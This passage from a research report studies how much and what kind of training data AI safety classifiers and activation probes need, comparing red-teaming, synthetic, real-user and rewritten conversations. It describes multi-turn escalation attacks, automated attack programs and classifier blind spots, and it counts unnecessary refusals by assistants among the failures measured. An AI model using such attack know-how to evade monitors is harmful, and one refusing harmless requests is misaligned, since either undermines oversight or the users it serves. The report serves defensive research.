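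- High-stakes situations, in chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor-patient dialogues and requests to tool-using agents.
- Replies harmful to a person, where an AI system makes an institutional decision, answers an everyday request, answers a request it should refuse, or gives advice on a personal dilemma.
- Replies that follow the user's instruction, as opposed to six kinds of failure. The assistant may refuse a harmless question, substitute a stereotyped answer, embellish a text or contradict a document that the user supplied. In the other two kinds it answers an earlier question again instead of the latest one, either about documents or in ordinary dialogue.

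Each kind has its own test set, and the 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations in total. The concept of harmful replies is the closest to what a safety classifier detects.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. Those with a size in their names have between 70 and 550 billion parameters. They worked from either a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave one example, or a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test. Checkervarty then trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, using eight random draws for most training-set sizes. The main experiments used activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, and others used three smaller models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

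The next table gives the mean AUROC over the four generators with the detailed prompt. The levelling-off point is the size after which no further doubling gained more than 0.01. The half-gain sizes are medians over fitted curves.

| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Levelling-off point | Median half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110 to 170 | 22 |
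| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110 to 350 | 22 |
| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 to over 590 | 164 |

For the first two concepts, going from 80 to 590 examples raised AUROC by only a few hundredths. For instruction following, the same increase added 0.13 on average and 0.21 with one of the generators. The difference may be larger than the gap between 22 and 164, because Checkervarty calculated no half-gain size for the 68 curves that stayed nearly flat, 49 of which came from instruction data on which the probe never got past chance.

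The figure of 80 examples excludes the labelled real conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. Each run ended when the score on a separate set of these conversations stopped improving. The sets came from the same sources as the test conversations and contained 290 conversations for harmful replies, 404 for instruction following and 1,908 for high-stakes situations. A developer with no real examples of the traffic would need another way to decide when to stop, and might get worse results from 80 synthetic conversations.

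The point at which more examples stop helping also depends on the host model. On the three smaller models, ten of 18 average curves were still rising at 590 examples, compared with two of 12 individual curves on Gemma. Probes for harmful replies levelled off at 170 examples on the 12-billion-parameter model but were still improving at 590 on the other two.

Checkervarty then calculated how much of the variation in the logarithm of half-gain size each factor explained across 383 curves. The concept and the test set together explained 42 to 45%, while the generator, the host model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. About half was unexplained by these factors, including roughly 22% from random variation between draws.

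The generator's small share is an average over all three concepts. In the curves for instruction, the concept that needed the most data, the generator explained 22 to 25% of the variation and the test set 20 to 21%. For that concept, the choice of generator mattered as much as the kind of conversation.

The prompt hardly affected the half-gain size but strongly affected the plateau. With three of the four generators, the detailed prompt raised AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 at 590 examples.

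### How far one kind covers another

Instruction following had six kinds of conversation and the other concepts had four, so its probes may have needed more data simply because they had more to learn. To test this, Checkervarty trained probes on three sets for each kind: examples of that kind only, the whole mixture, and the mixture without that kind. Probes from all three sets were then tested on that kind.

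*R* is the half-gain size of the whole mixture divided by the half-gain size of the kind's own examples. If all kinds are interchangeable, *R* is 1. If there are *K* equally common kinds and examples of one are useless for the others, only one conversation in *K* helps with a given kind, so *R* is *K*.

*G* is the improvement from training on the mixture without the chosen kind of conversation, divided by the improvement from training on the whole mixture. A value of 0.9 means that a probe trained on no examples of that kind still got 90% of the improvement.

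The transfer score *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds in the same training set. Unlike *R* and *G*, it doesn't require learning curves or a separate test set.

Checkervarty repeated the test with real conversations. The table gives medians for both versions.

| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, whole mixture | *R* | *G* | *T* |
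|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | Synthetic | 6.9 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes situations | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | Synthetic | 7.2 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful replies | Real | 8.9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | Synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

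(The median of several ratios differs from the ratio of two medians, which is why 117 divided by 11 isn't 5.3.)

For every concept, a probe needed about 7 to 17 examples of its own kind to reach half the gain. With the whole synthetic mixture, instruction following needed 9.8 times as many examples as the average of the other two concepts. With examples of its own kind, it needed only 1.6 times as many. Poor coverage therefore accounts for 79% of the difference between instruction following and the other concepts on a logarithmic scale, or 66% with real conversations.

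The likely reason is that high-stakes conversations have more in common with each other than instruction failures do. A dangerous operation and a tornado warning are both high-stakes because a mistake could hurt someone. An unnecessary refusal and an answer that contradicts a document have little in common except that the user didn't get what they asked for. A probe trained on real examples of unnecessary refusals performed near chance on all five other kinds of instruction failure.

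One kind of conversation can also cover another without the reverse being true. The probe kept 85% of its gain on refusals when it was trained without any, but training on refusals helped very little with the other failures. A developer deciding whether to collect a kind of conversation needs to know how well the others cover it, since the reverse result may differ.

*G* comes closest of the three statistics to measuring performance on an unfamiliar kind of conversation. For harmful replies, its median with synthetic data is 0.90, but it varies widely between kinds. On requests that the assistant should refuse, which are central to most safety classifiers, a probe trained without examples of that kind got only 35% of the gain. On everyday requests, the mixture did better without examples of that kind than with them. Many labels in the everyday test set seem to depend on the user's request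 instead of the reply, so good examples of harmful replies may not help much there.

Some kinds of conversation may need more than about ten examples of their own. The synthetic own-kind curves stopped at 80 examples, so they could have missed later improvement. Checkervarty also had a generator write a larger set for each kind separately and trained on up to 540 examples. The median half-gain size was then 38 for instruction following, while six of the eight test sets for the other concepts had values of 20 or less. With real conversations, the fitted own-kind plateaus were already 0.99 to 1.00, which supports the smaller estimates.

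Other probes have also learned from very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using hundreds or thousands of negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC. A developer with few examples of a rare attack may therefore benefit from adding many ordinary conversations, though spam is a much simpler concept than most harm in conversation.

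Rewriting the same few examples is a limited substitute for collecting more. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write new spam based on one to ten real emails. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but a tenfold or twentyfold increase produced worse probes than moderate expansion. The probes seemed to learn the language model's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

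### A rule for sizing the training set

Checkervarty turned these measurements into a budget rule for developers who haven't seen the traffic their probe will monitor. They list the kinds of conversation that the concept covers, generate some examples of each and measure *T*. The rule then estimates how many times more examples the whole mixture needs than a single kind:

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

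The rule is a straight line between two extremes. At *T* = 1, a probe trained on one kind works perfectly on the others, so *R* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, it does no better than chance on them, so *R* = *K*. The rule has no parameters fitted to the measured values.

For harmful replies, *K* = 4 and *T* = 0.86, so

*R* = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.14 = 1.84.

For instruction following, *K* = 6 and *T* = 0.80, so

*R* = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0.

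The measured values were 2.1 and 5.3. The rule comes close for harmful replies but gives little more than half the measured value for instruction following. (Taking the median for each test set first gives 6.3 for instruction following, which makes the gap wider.)

To get a target size for 90% of the gain, the developer multiplies *R* by the half-gain size for a single kind, then multiplies the result by three if *k* = 2 or nine if *k* = 1. These factors come from the curve formula. The table shows both cases as a range.

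| | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size for one kind | 7.2 | 11 |
| *R* from the rule | 1.84 | 3.0 |
| Half-gain size for the mixture, from the rule | 13 | 33 |
| Half-gain size for the mixture, measured | 18 | 117 |
| Examples for 90% of the gain, from the rule | 40 to 119 | 99 to 297 |
| Examples for 90% of the gain, from the measured value | 54 to 162 | 351 to 1,053 |

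The estimate would give a developer a sensible first batch for harmful replies, but less than a third of the data they need for instruction following. Part of the error comes from multiplying medians, since even using the measured *R* would give 11 × 5.3, or 58, instead of 117.

The low estimate also comes from using synthetic conversations to measure *T*. When Checkervarty tested the same probes on the real test sets, *T* fell from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction following, which would raise the estimated *R* to 4.4. A generator probably gives its good and bad replies some shared features across kinds of conversation, which makes a probe appear to transfer better than it does. But the correction makes the estimate worse for high-stakes situations, where *T* fell from 0.98 to 0.80. The estimated *R* would rise from 1.1 to 2.2, while the measured value was 1.2.

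For individual test sets, the rule's estimate fell within a factor of two of the measured *R* in 12 of 14 cases with real conversations and 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. Guessing 2.5 every time would have done so in 11 of 14 and 7 of 13. Although that constant was chosen with hindsight, the comparison suggests that the rule adds little information about any particular kind of conversation. Checkervarty likewise found that *T* didn't predict which instruction test sets needed more data.

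*T* put the three concepts in the right order, but with only three, a statistic unrelated to data needs would do so one time in six. A low *T* is a good reason to collect more examples of every kind, but a developer should use the resulting number only to choose the first batch and then draw a learning curve.

None of this is a reason to leave out a known kind of conversation. When training on one kind also teaches the classifier to handle the others, a mixture works about as well as the same number of examples of one kind, so including them all takes little more than the effort of describing them. Otherwise, the classifier needs examples of every kind. How well the kinds cover each other mostly determines how many examples the developer needs in total, and whether they have to keep looking for kinds they haven't thought of.

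### When the answer depends on an earlier message

Most of the conversations Checkervarty used were short. The general prompt specified one message from each side, the detailed prompt allowed longer exchanges of up to 600 words, and the probes processed at most 1,024 tokens. None of the test sets contained long attacks that escalate gradually.

The two test sets on repeated answers come closest to that problem. To recognise that an assistant has answered an earlier question again, a probe has to relate the last reply to both that question and the latest one. These test sets also showed the largest gains from more data. Mean AUROC rose from 0.65 with 80 examples to 0.83 with 590 on the test set with documents, and from 0.61 to 0.78 on the one with ordinary dialogue. When a generator wrote separate training data for each kind, the probes performed at chance with 30 examples and were still improving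 at 540.

Tasks with many turns weren't always difficult. The doctor-patient dialogues had many short turns, but 80 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.96 at detecting high stakes, and 590 examples added less than 0.01. A detail such as a cancer diagnosis can reveal the stakes wherever it appears. A multi-turn attack with an openly harmful final message may resemble these dialogues. An attack that spreads the evidence over several harmless-looking messages may be more like the repeated answers, and a classifier would then need far more than 80 examples to detect it.

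Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included short prompts, synthetic conversations that start harmlessly and become openly malicious, and hard negatives that develop in a similar way but stay harmless. The probe they selected for further experiments still missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of the short ones, and flagged 11% of the multi-turn hard negatives. These results come from one training mixture, so they don't show whether more conversations would close the gap between multi-turn and short attacks.

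The same experiments show that coverage depends on the classifier's design as well as on the concept. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks in very long prompts full of computer code. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the miss rate on long prompts to 1% but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts without training on any long prompts.

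When training on one kind of conversation doesn't generalise to another, changing the classifier's design can sometimes replace collecting new data. It worked here because the harmful request was still intact somewhere in the prompt. Using the highest score from any short stretch would help much less if the harm appeared only when several distant messages were read together.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and the missing experiment

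Fine-tuned models may benefit more from breadth than probes do. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole language model to recognise wrong answers. When trained on one type of task, it generalised worse than the probes, but when trained on all 14, it reached 78% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with about 70% for the probes. A fine-tuned model has more freedom to learn both the quirks of a narrow dataset and what varied datasets have in common. Breadth may therefore help a developer fine-tuning a guard model more than Checkervarty's results suggest, and the figure of 7 to 17 examples per kind may not apply.

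Sreedhar and colleagues found that a reasoning guard trained on 500 examples performed nearly as well as one trained on the full set. They presented the experiment as a test of whether such a guard needs diverse data, but they drew the 500 at random from a varied dataset, so the sample probably still included most of the common kinds of conversation. The experiment reduced the number of examples of each kind much more than the number of kinds, and its result fits the idea that each kind needs few examples.

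Pham and colleagues came closer to testing breadth by training their guard on the same 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats. Its F1 was 57 points higher than the starting model's on an unfamiliar format for agent logs, and 61 and 18 points higher on two benchmarks with unfamiliar policies. Existing guards built for one of these tasks often failed at another. The gains can't be credited to breadth alone, because training also pushed the guard to represent different versions of a case similarly.

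Training on a few variants can sometimes be enough for a classifier to generalise. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutral text failed after trivial changes in wording, while probes trained on four styles also worked on unseen styles. But this doesn't show whether training on role-play helps a classifier recognise gradual escalation, because a new style changes only how a text is written. Transfer between those kinds of conversation could resemble the results for either high-stakes situations or instruction following.

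Hu and colleagues' data would be a good starting point for finding out. Their test conversations average about 1,962 tokens, nearly twice Checkervarty's limit, and their eight groups of attack strategies could serve as the kinds of conversation. Each group would also need harmless conversations that match its attacks in length and in how they develop. The smallest group has 253 attacks, so a balanced training set could include about 250 attacks and 250 harmless conversations for each group.

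A pilot would take only eight training runs, one for each strategy. Testing each classifier on the other seven strategies would give 56 transfer scores. The developer could then draw three learning curves for each strategy, training on its own examples, the whole mixture and the mixture without it. They would need eight training sets with a single strategy, eight with one strategy left out, and one with the whole mixture, or 17 in total. With five sizes and three random draws per size, the experiment would take 255 runs, which is easy for probes and feasible for a small fine-tuned guard.

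The final test should use conversations from sources absent from training and measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The developer would also have to set aside attacks that combine several strategies, because they would make coverage look better than it is. If *G* were high, collecting more examples of known strategies would be a reasonable way to prepare for new ones. If it were low, the money would be better spent on finding strategies the training set lacks.

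## Choosing the sources of training conversations

When a training set lacks some strategies, it is often because of where the developer got the conversations. Conversations from crowdworkers, attack programs and ordinary users differ in style and purpose. The source also affects how many of the labels are correct. The table compares five common sources.

| Source | Cost | Realism | Variety | Labels | How the typical failure shows in testing |
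|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Highest | High, although the attackers work for pay | Depends on a few prolific people | Attackers and reviewers often disagree | Recall falls on attackers absent from training |
| Automated red-teaming | Low once the program works | Moderate | Many subjects, one program's habits | A judge model decides | High recall on this program's attacks, low on another's |
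| A model writing from a policy | Low | Often too polished and explicit | No wider than the policy and prompt | The text may not fit the label requested | Good scores on synthetic data, false alarms on real users |
| Real user traffic | Low for text, high for privacy and labelling | Highest | Wide, but serious harm is rare | None at first | Many "false alarms" turn out to be correct |
| Rewritten copies | Lowest | No better than the original | New wording, same situations | The old label may no longer fit | Recall rises on copies of known examples but not on new ones |

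### People paid to attack a model

An early large collection came from Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts, most of them one to four turns long, to get language models to behave badly. The models and attacks are now dated, but a similar exercise today could easily run into the same problems.

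Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. At that rate the whole set would cost about $58,000 to $74,000, excluding platform fees and staff time. Careful attacks cost more. Li and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers and gave them up to half an hour per attempt, which would cost up to $10 at the $20 an hour Anthropic paid a smaller group of workers.

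Paying workers per conversation rewards speed. Some workers reused one sentence, changing only the group to insult and the first letter of the insult. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each. A fair test should therefore use conversations from workers who contributed none of the training data.

The large number of attempts also didn't guarantee breadth. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The collection also lacked role-play attacks, which Anthropic's staff found to work in informal testing. Every taxonomy of multi-turn attacks compared earlier in this report includes role play.

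The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Fleiss's kappa for all four raters was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the workers' own ratings raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that crowdworkers could judge whether technical instructions, for example about weapons, would work.

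### What an automated attacker leaves in the data

Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with a language model. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, used this approach to build XGuard-Train, which contains 30,695 conversations in 13 risk categories with an average of 5.10 turns. (The similarly named benchmark that Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, describe is unrelated. It has 3,840 prompts about extremist content, and it grades models' replies on five levels of danger.)

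XGuard-Train contains about three conversations built from each of 10,000 harmful requests. A developer who splits the data should keep conversations from the same request together.

Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train to teach chat models to refuse, so they replaced the harmful replies in successful attacks with refusals. A developer can still use the conversations to train a classifier to recognise attempted attacks, but has to obtain and label new replies to train one that recognises harmful replies. *SafeDream* uses XGuard-Train to measure how many turns before the first harmful reply a detector flags the conversation, but it's unclear where the harmful replies came from.

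The labels also depend on which model judges whether an attack succeeded, in this case GPT-4o. In tests on a standard set of harmful requests, GPT-4o's judgments agreed with those of a classifier built for that set in 84.5% of cases, and with those of Llama Guard 3 in 69.1%. Switching judges could therefore change a large share of the labels.

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that training on one program's attacks helps mostly against that program. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a chat model, on general instructions alone or combined with either SafeMTData or 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. SafeMTData is an older, smaller set of attacks generated by a program called ActorAttack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after fine-tuning.

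| Safety data added | X-Teaming attacks | ActorAttack attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each dataset worked well against the program that had produced it but did little against the other program. Dataset size can't explain this, because the smaller dataset did better than the larger one against one program and worse against the other. The experiment measured refusals by a chat model, so the effect on a separate classifier might differ.

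The pattern appeared even though Rahman and colleagues had designed their program to produce varied attacks. Its attack plans scored 0.702 on a measure of how much texts differ from each other, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack's. The difference was smaller for the messages the programs sent, at 0.466 against 0.288. Training on conversations from several attack programs and testing on those from another would show whether the variety helps with unfamiliar attackers.

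### Writing conversations from a policy

A model can write both sides of a training conversation from a description of what the policy allows and prohibits, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The developer can request any number of examples for each category without waiting for an attack to succeed. This is especially useful for rare harms.

The generator can only follow the descriptions it receives, and Checkervarty found that a more detailed prompt could raise a probe's plateau considerably. Omissions are hard to notice in a large synthetic set. GPT-4 produced 85% of WildGuard's training data, and when Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) analysed the topics in WildGuard's data for *AEGIS2.0*, they found few examples about suicide and self-harm or child sexual abuse. Real prompts can leave gaps too. Ghosh and colleagues' own collection, which draws on human-written prompts,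 has too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors.

Licence restrictions might force a company to pay for new conversations even when a free set exists. According to Ghosh and colleagues, for example, the use of GPT-4 restricts commercial use of WildGuard's training data.

### Real users are not harmless by default

Researchers often take harmless training conversations from collections of ordinary chats. UltraChat, which Hu and colleagues used, contains conversations in which language models wrote both sides. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected 1,039,785 of these between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations.

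About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7%, or roughly 38,000, have more than ten. These long conversations help test whether a classifier treats length itself as a sign of harm. Among English conversations, 61.9% began with a request for writing help, and these include many examples of fiction about crime and violence that a classifier shouldn't flag automatically.

But some of the content is toxic. Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation API, on every message. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and Moderation flagged 6.05%. At least one flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic.

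If a developer removed the messages that Moderation flags and labelled the rest harmless, Detoxify would still flag 4.7% of the remaining messages. The overlap between the classifiers also gives a rough estimate of the share of all messages that are toxic, including those both missed. Moderation flagged 46% (3.73/8.12) of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If it also flagged 46% of all toxic messages, the true share would be about 13% (6.05%/0.46). This estimate assumes that all flags are correct and that the classifiers' errors are independent. It would be too high if some flags were incorrect, and too low if the classifiers tended to miss the same messages.

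A contaminated sample can also make the decision threshold too high. Suppose 5% of a developer's supposedly harmless conversations are actually harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the whole sample exceeds. A perfect classifier would give the harmful conversations the highest scores, so the threshold would fall among them and the classifier would miss about four-fifths of similar harmful conversations. Someone has to read the highest-scoring conversations before setting a threshold this way.

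Real traffic is a weaker source of harmful examples. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user messages that Moderation flagged, so only about 0.7% of all user messages were flagged for any other kind of harm. A polite request for help with fraud may not trigger a toxicity classifier. Many jailbreaks are also copies. Zhao and colleagues found seven jailbreak prompts from the internet a total of 9,845 times, and 211 users accounted for the 3,903 uses of the most common one. A developer who doesn't remove these copies may think a classifier recognises an attack strategy when it only recognises a popular prompt.

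One platform's traffic is also a poor substitute for another's. In *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of real conversations from five platforms, the mean Detoxify score was 0.041 for Claude, 0.015 for ChatGPT and 0.009 for Perplexity. The median conversation had two turns on ChatGPT and Claude but one on Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A developer whose product has longer conversations would need to select the longer ones or collect some of their own.

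### Borrowing and rewriting examples

Rewriting existing examples is the cheapest way to enlarge a training set. The copies add new wording but usually keep the same user, aim and situation. Rewriting can also make the label wrong, for instance if a paraphrase removes the one early remark that made the last request harmful. Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiment with spam also suggests keeping the expansion small.

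An older alternative is to borrow similar examples from other categories. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) did this for a new safety rule with only five labelled examples. They fine-tuned PaLM on four other rules, then adapted it to the new one by prompt-tuning on the five examples plus the 100 most similar examples from the other four rules.

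They repeated this for five rules in each of two tasks: placing actions on a five-point moral scale and detecting toxic Wikipedia comments. The table gives averages over the five rules, with similarity measured by shared words.

| Data for the new rule | F1, moral judgements | AUROC, toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| Five examples | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| Five, plus 100 random examples | 24.2 | Not given |
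| Five, plus 100 similar examples | 37.4 | 0.89 |

Adding 100 random examples barely helped, so the improvement came from choosing relevant ones. Balashankar and colleagues found little benefit from adding more than 100 examples. The borrowed examples were all in the model's original fine-tuning data, so they contained no new information. Training on them again alongside the five new examples presumably made the model use more of the knowledge most relevant to the new rule.

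The method works only if the older rules contain something similar to the new one. Some of the toxicity rules overlapped heavily (the labels "toxic" and "obscene" had a correlation of 0.68), although results also improved for rules with less overlap. Both tasks used short texts instead of conversations. An F1 of 37 is also too low for most uses. For a new multi-turn strategy, choosing conversations by similar vocabulary could select ones on the same subject instead of ones that develop in the same way.

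### Matching harmless conversations to attacks

If the harmful conversations in a training set are all about weapons and drugs, and the harmless ones are all about cooking and travel, a classifier can separate them by topic alone. It may then flag a pharmacist who asks about overdoses and miss an attack on an unfamiliar subject. *False Sense of Security* (2026) reports a related problem in activation probes for malicious prompts. After experiments with semantically cleaned data, it concludes that both the probes and the tests need to be redesigned.

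Hard negatives, which resemble harmful conversations, are meant to remove such shortcuts. *SafeDream* describes an automated way to make them:

1. Identify the topic of an attack from its first user message.
2. Have GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on that topic with a similar number of turns.
3. Check every turn with the three classifiers that label the attacks, and generate the conversation again if any turn looks harmful.

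*SafeDream* claims that the only remaining difference is how the conversation develops. But the matching leaves several other differences:

- The topic matches only at the beginning. An attack may start with school chemistry and end with a weapon, while the harmless conversation stays with school chemistry. The classifier can still use the topic of the later messages.
- GPT-4o wrote all the harmless conversations, while other models or people wrote the attacks' messages. Differences in style could therefore reveal the label.
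- The check in step 3 discards harmless conversations that existing classifiers wrongly flag, and these would often be the most useful hard negatives.

*SafeDream* offers an experiment as evidence that its detector relies on how the conversation develops. The detector's AUROC on XGuard-Train fell from 0.908 to 0.633 when the turns were in random order. A version that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, close to chance.

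The drop shows that order affects the detector, but not that the detector has learned to recognise intent. It could have learned to treat a dangerous topic at the end of a conversation as a warning sign, and shuffling would disrupt this too. The turn-by-turn version's low score doesn't prove that single turns lack useful evidence, since SelfDefend, an existing guard that also judges each turn separately, scored 0.818 on the same data.

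The experiment did not include a detector trained on unmatched harmless conversations, so the benefit of matching is unknown. To measure it, a developer could train one detector on matched harmless conversations and another on the same number of unmatched ones, then compare their recall at a fixed false-positive rate on real conversations. The reported false-positive rate of 7.9% comes from GPT-4o's conversations and may not apply to real users.

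With little extra work, the developer could match the two classes more closely by having the program that writes the attacks also write conversations on the same subjects with a harmless aim. The developer could then train a simple classifier on only the first message, or only the message lengths. If it scores well above chance, the data still contain a shortcut.

### Human labels and a jury of models

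The Aegis 2.0 dataset suggests that careful labels can partly compensate for a smaller training set. Its 34,248 samples consist of 16,880 standalone prompts and 17,368 prompts paired with a reply. The prompts come from existing collections, including Anthropic's. Twelve annotators labelled the samples over six months. Each sample received at least three labels, and the annotators agreed about 74% of the time. They could mark a case as needing caution or describe a risk that the categories didn't cover. Ghosh and colleagues turned these descriptions into nine more categories.

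The annotators gave each prompt-reply pair a single label. If the pair was labelled safe, the reply was safe too, but the reply in an unsafe pair could still be a refusal, so three language models voted on whether the reply in each unsafe pair was harmful.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these data and compared it with existing guard models. The table shows F1 scores, and the last two columns are for the Aegis 2.0 test set.

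| Classifier | Training examples | OpenAI prompts | WildGuard prompts | WildGuard replies | XSTest replies | Aegis prompts | Aegis replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis guard | About 32,000 | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| WildGuard | About 87,000 | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | Not public | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.773 | 0.657 |

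On the first four tests, the Aegis guard averaged 0.808 and WildGuard 0.828, although the Aegis guard had little more than a third as many training examples. (The figure of 92,000 that *Protect* gives for WildGuard includes its test data.) Most of the difference depends on who supplied the test. WildGuard had an advantage on its own data and XSTest, and the Aegis guard on the Aegis data. The OpenAI prompts were unfamiliar to both, and there the Aegis guard scored higher. (Ghosh and colleagues report an average of 0.764 for Llama Guard, but its four scores average 0.790, so the Aegis guard's lead over it is smaller than it appears.)

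The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. In addition, Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury models and their instructions partly by how well the resulting labels matched WildGuard's, which could have helped the Aegis guard on tests with similar labels.

Changing only the labels gives clearer evidence. In a version without the synthetic refusals or the nine extra categories, Ghosh and colleagues replaced the jury's verdicts with the labels for whole pairs. F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuard's replies and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest's, while the scores on prompts changed by at most 0.03. The texts were the same, but many of the refusals in the training data were now labelled "unsafe". Adding 5,200 refusals to a version with correct labels and all the categories raised the average over the four tests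 by only 0.005.

Training data from a related task can also help. Ghosh and colleagues added 1,080 multi-turn dialogues in which an assistant had to decide whether the user was still on an allowed topic. Average F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on four risk categories that were missing from the safety data. The test prompts for these categories were synthetic, so the gain may differ with real users.

### Replies from other models

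Because the deployed model rarely produces harmful replies, developers often train the classifier on replies from a different model. In Aegis 2.0, Gemma-2-27B wrote the 5,200 synthetic refusals, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, an older model that complied with many harmful requests, wrote all the other replies. Since every Gemma reply in the set is a refusal, a classifier could learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign that a reply is safe.

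Activation probes may be especially sensitive to which model wrote the training replies, because they use the monitored model's activations. When the monitored model processes a reply it would be very unlikely to write, its activations may differ from those it produces when it breaks the rules itself. A probe that works on another model's replies could then miss violations by the monitored model.

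To test for this, a developer can collect the monitored model's replies to the same user messages and label them. The developer can then train one classifier on the borrowed replies and another on the new ones, keeping the number of replies and the share of harmful examples the same, and test both on held-out conversations with the monitored model. If the new replies include too few harmful examples for training, they can still be used as test data.

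### The cost of wrong labels

Label errors increase the amount of data a classifier needs. Suppose half of the training conversations are harmful, and a fraction η of all labels are wrong at random. Then a fraction η of the conversations labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the same fraction of those labelled harmless are actually harmful. For any feature the classifier might use, the difference between the two groups' averages shrinks to (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η of its true size.

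Random variation in a measured difference falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the classifier needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many to detect the smaller difference equally well.

| Labels wrong at random | Examples needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |

If annotators make errors independently and at the same rate on a yes/no question, an agreement rate of 74% implies that each gets about 15% of labels wrong, not 26%. Two annotators with error probability *e* agree with probability *e*² + (1 − *e*)², which equals 74% when *e* is about 15%. A majority vote of three such annotators is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about 6%.

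With these error rates, a conversation with one label is worth 0.48 of a perfectly labelled one, and a conversation with three labels is worth 0.76. If conversations are free, labelling three of them once each therefore gives more information (1.44) than labelling one three times. Labelling each conversation three times becomes better value for money when a conversation costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a label. Conversations from real traffic will often cost less than this, and those from expert red-teaming will often cost much more.

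The calculation applies only to random errors. Annotators also make some of the same mistakes, especially on ambiguous conversations, and a majority vote can't remove these. More examples don't help either if the labels are wrong in a consistent way. With Ghosh and colleagues' original labels for whole pairs, ten times as many conversations would mostly have taught the classifier more firmly that refusals are harmful.

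## How far single-turn training data carries over to conversations

Most public safety datasets contain single prompts or prompts paired with one reply. A developer may therefore have tens of thousands of labelled messages but hardly any labelled conversations, and want to know how many conversations the messages can replace.

A developer could measure how many training conversations single-turn messages can replace by training classifiers on different mixtures of the two and testing them all on the same held-out conversations. If 10,000 messages plus 200 conversations gave the same recall as 2,000 conversations alone, the messages would have replaced 1,800 conversations. The closest studies vary only one of the two amounts, or neither, so they can't show how many conversations a given number of messages replaces.

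In the 2020 experiment by Xu and colleagues, training on conversations cut down to single turns gave about 88% of the F1 gain from full conversations. This is encouraging, but the single turns came from the same collection exercise as the test conversations, which is rarely true of a public dataset that a developer downloads.

### More single messages, tested on conversations

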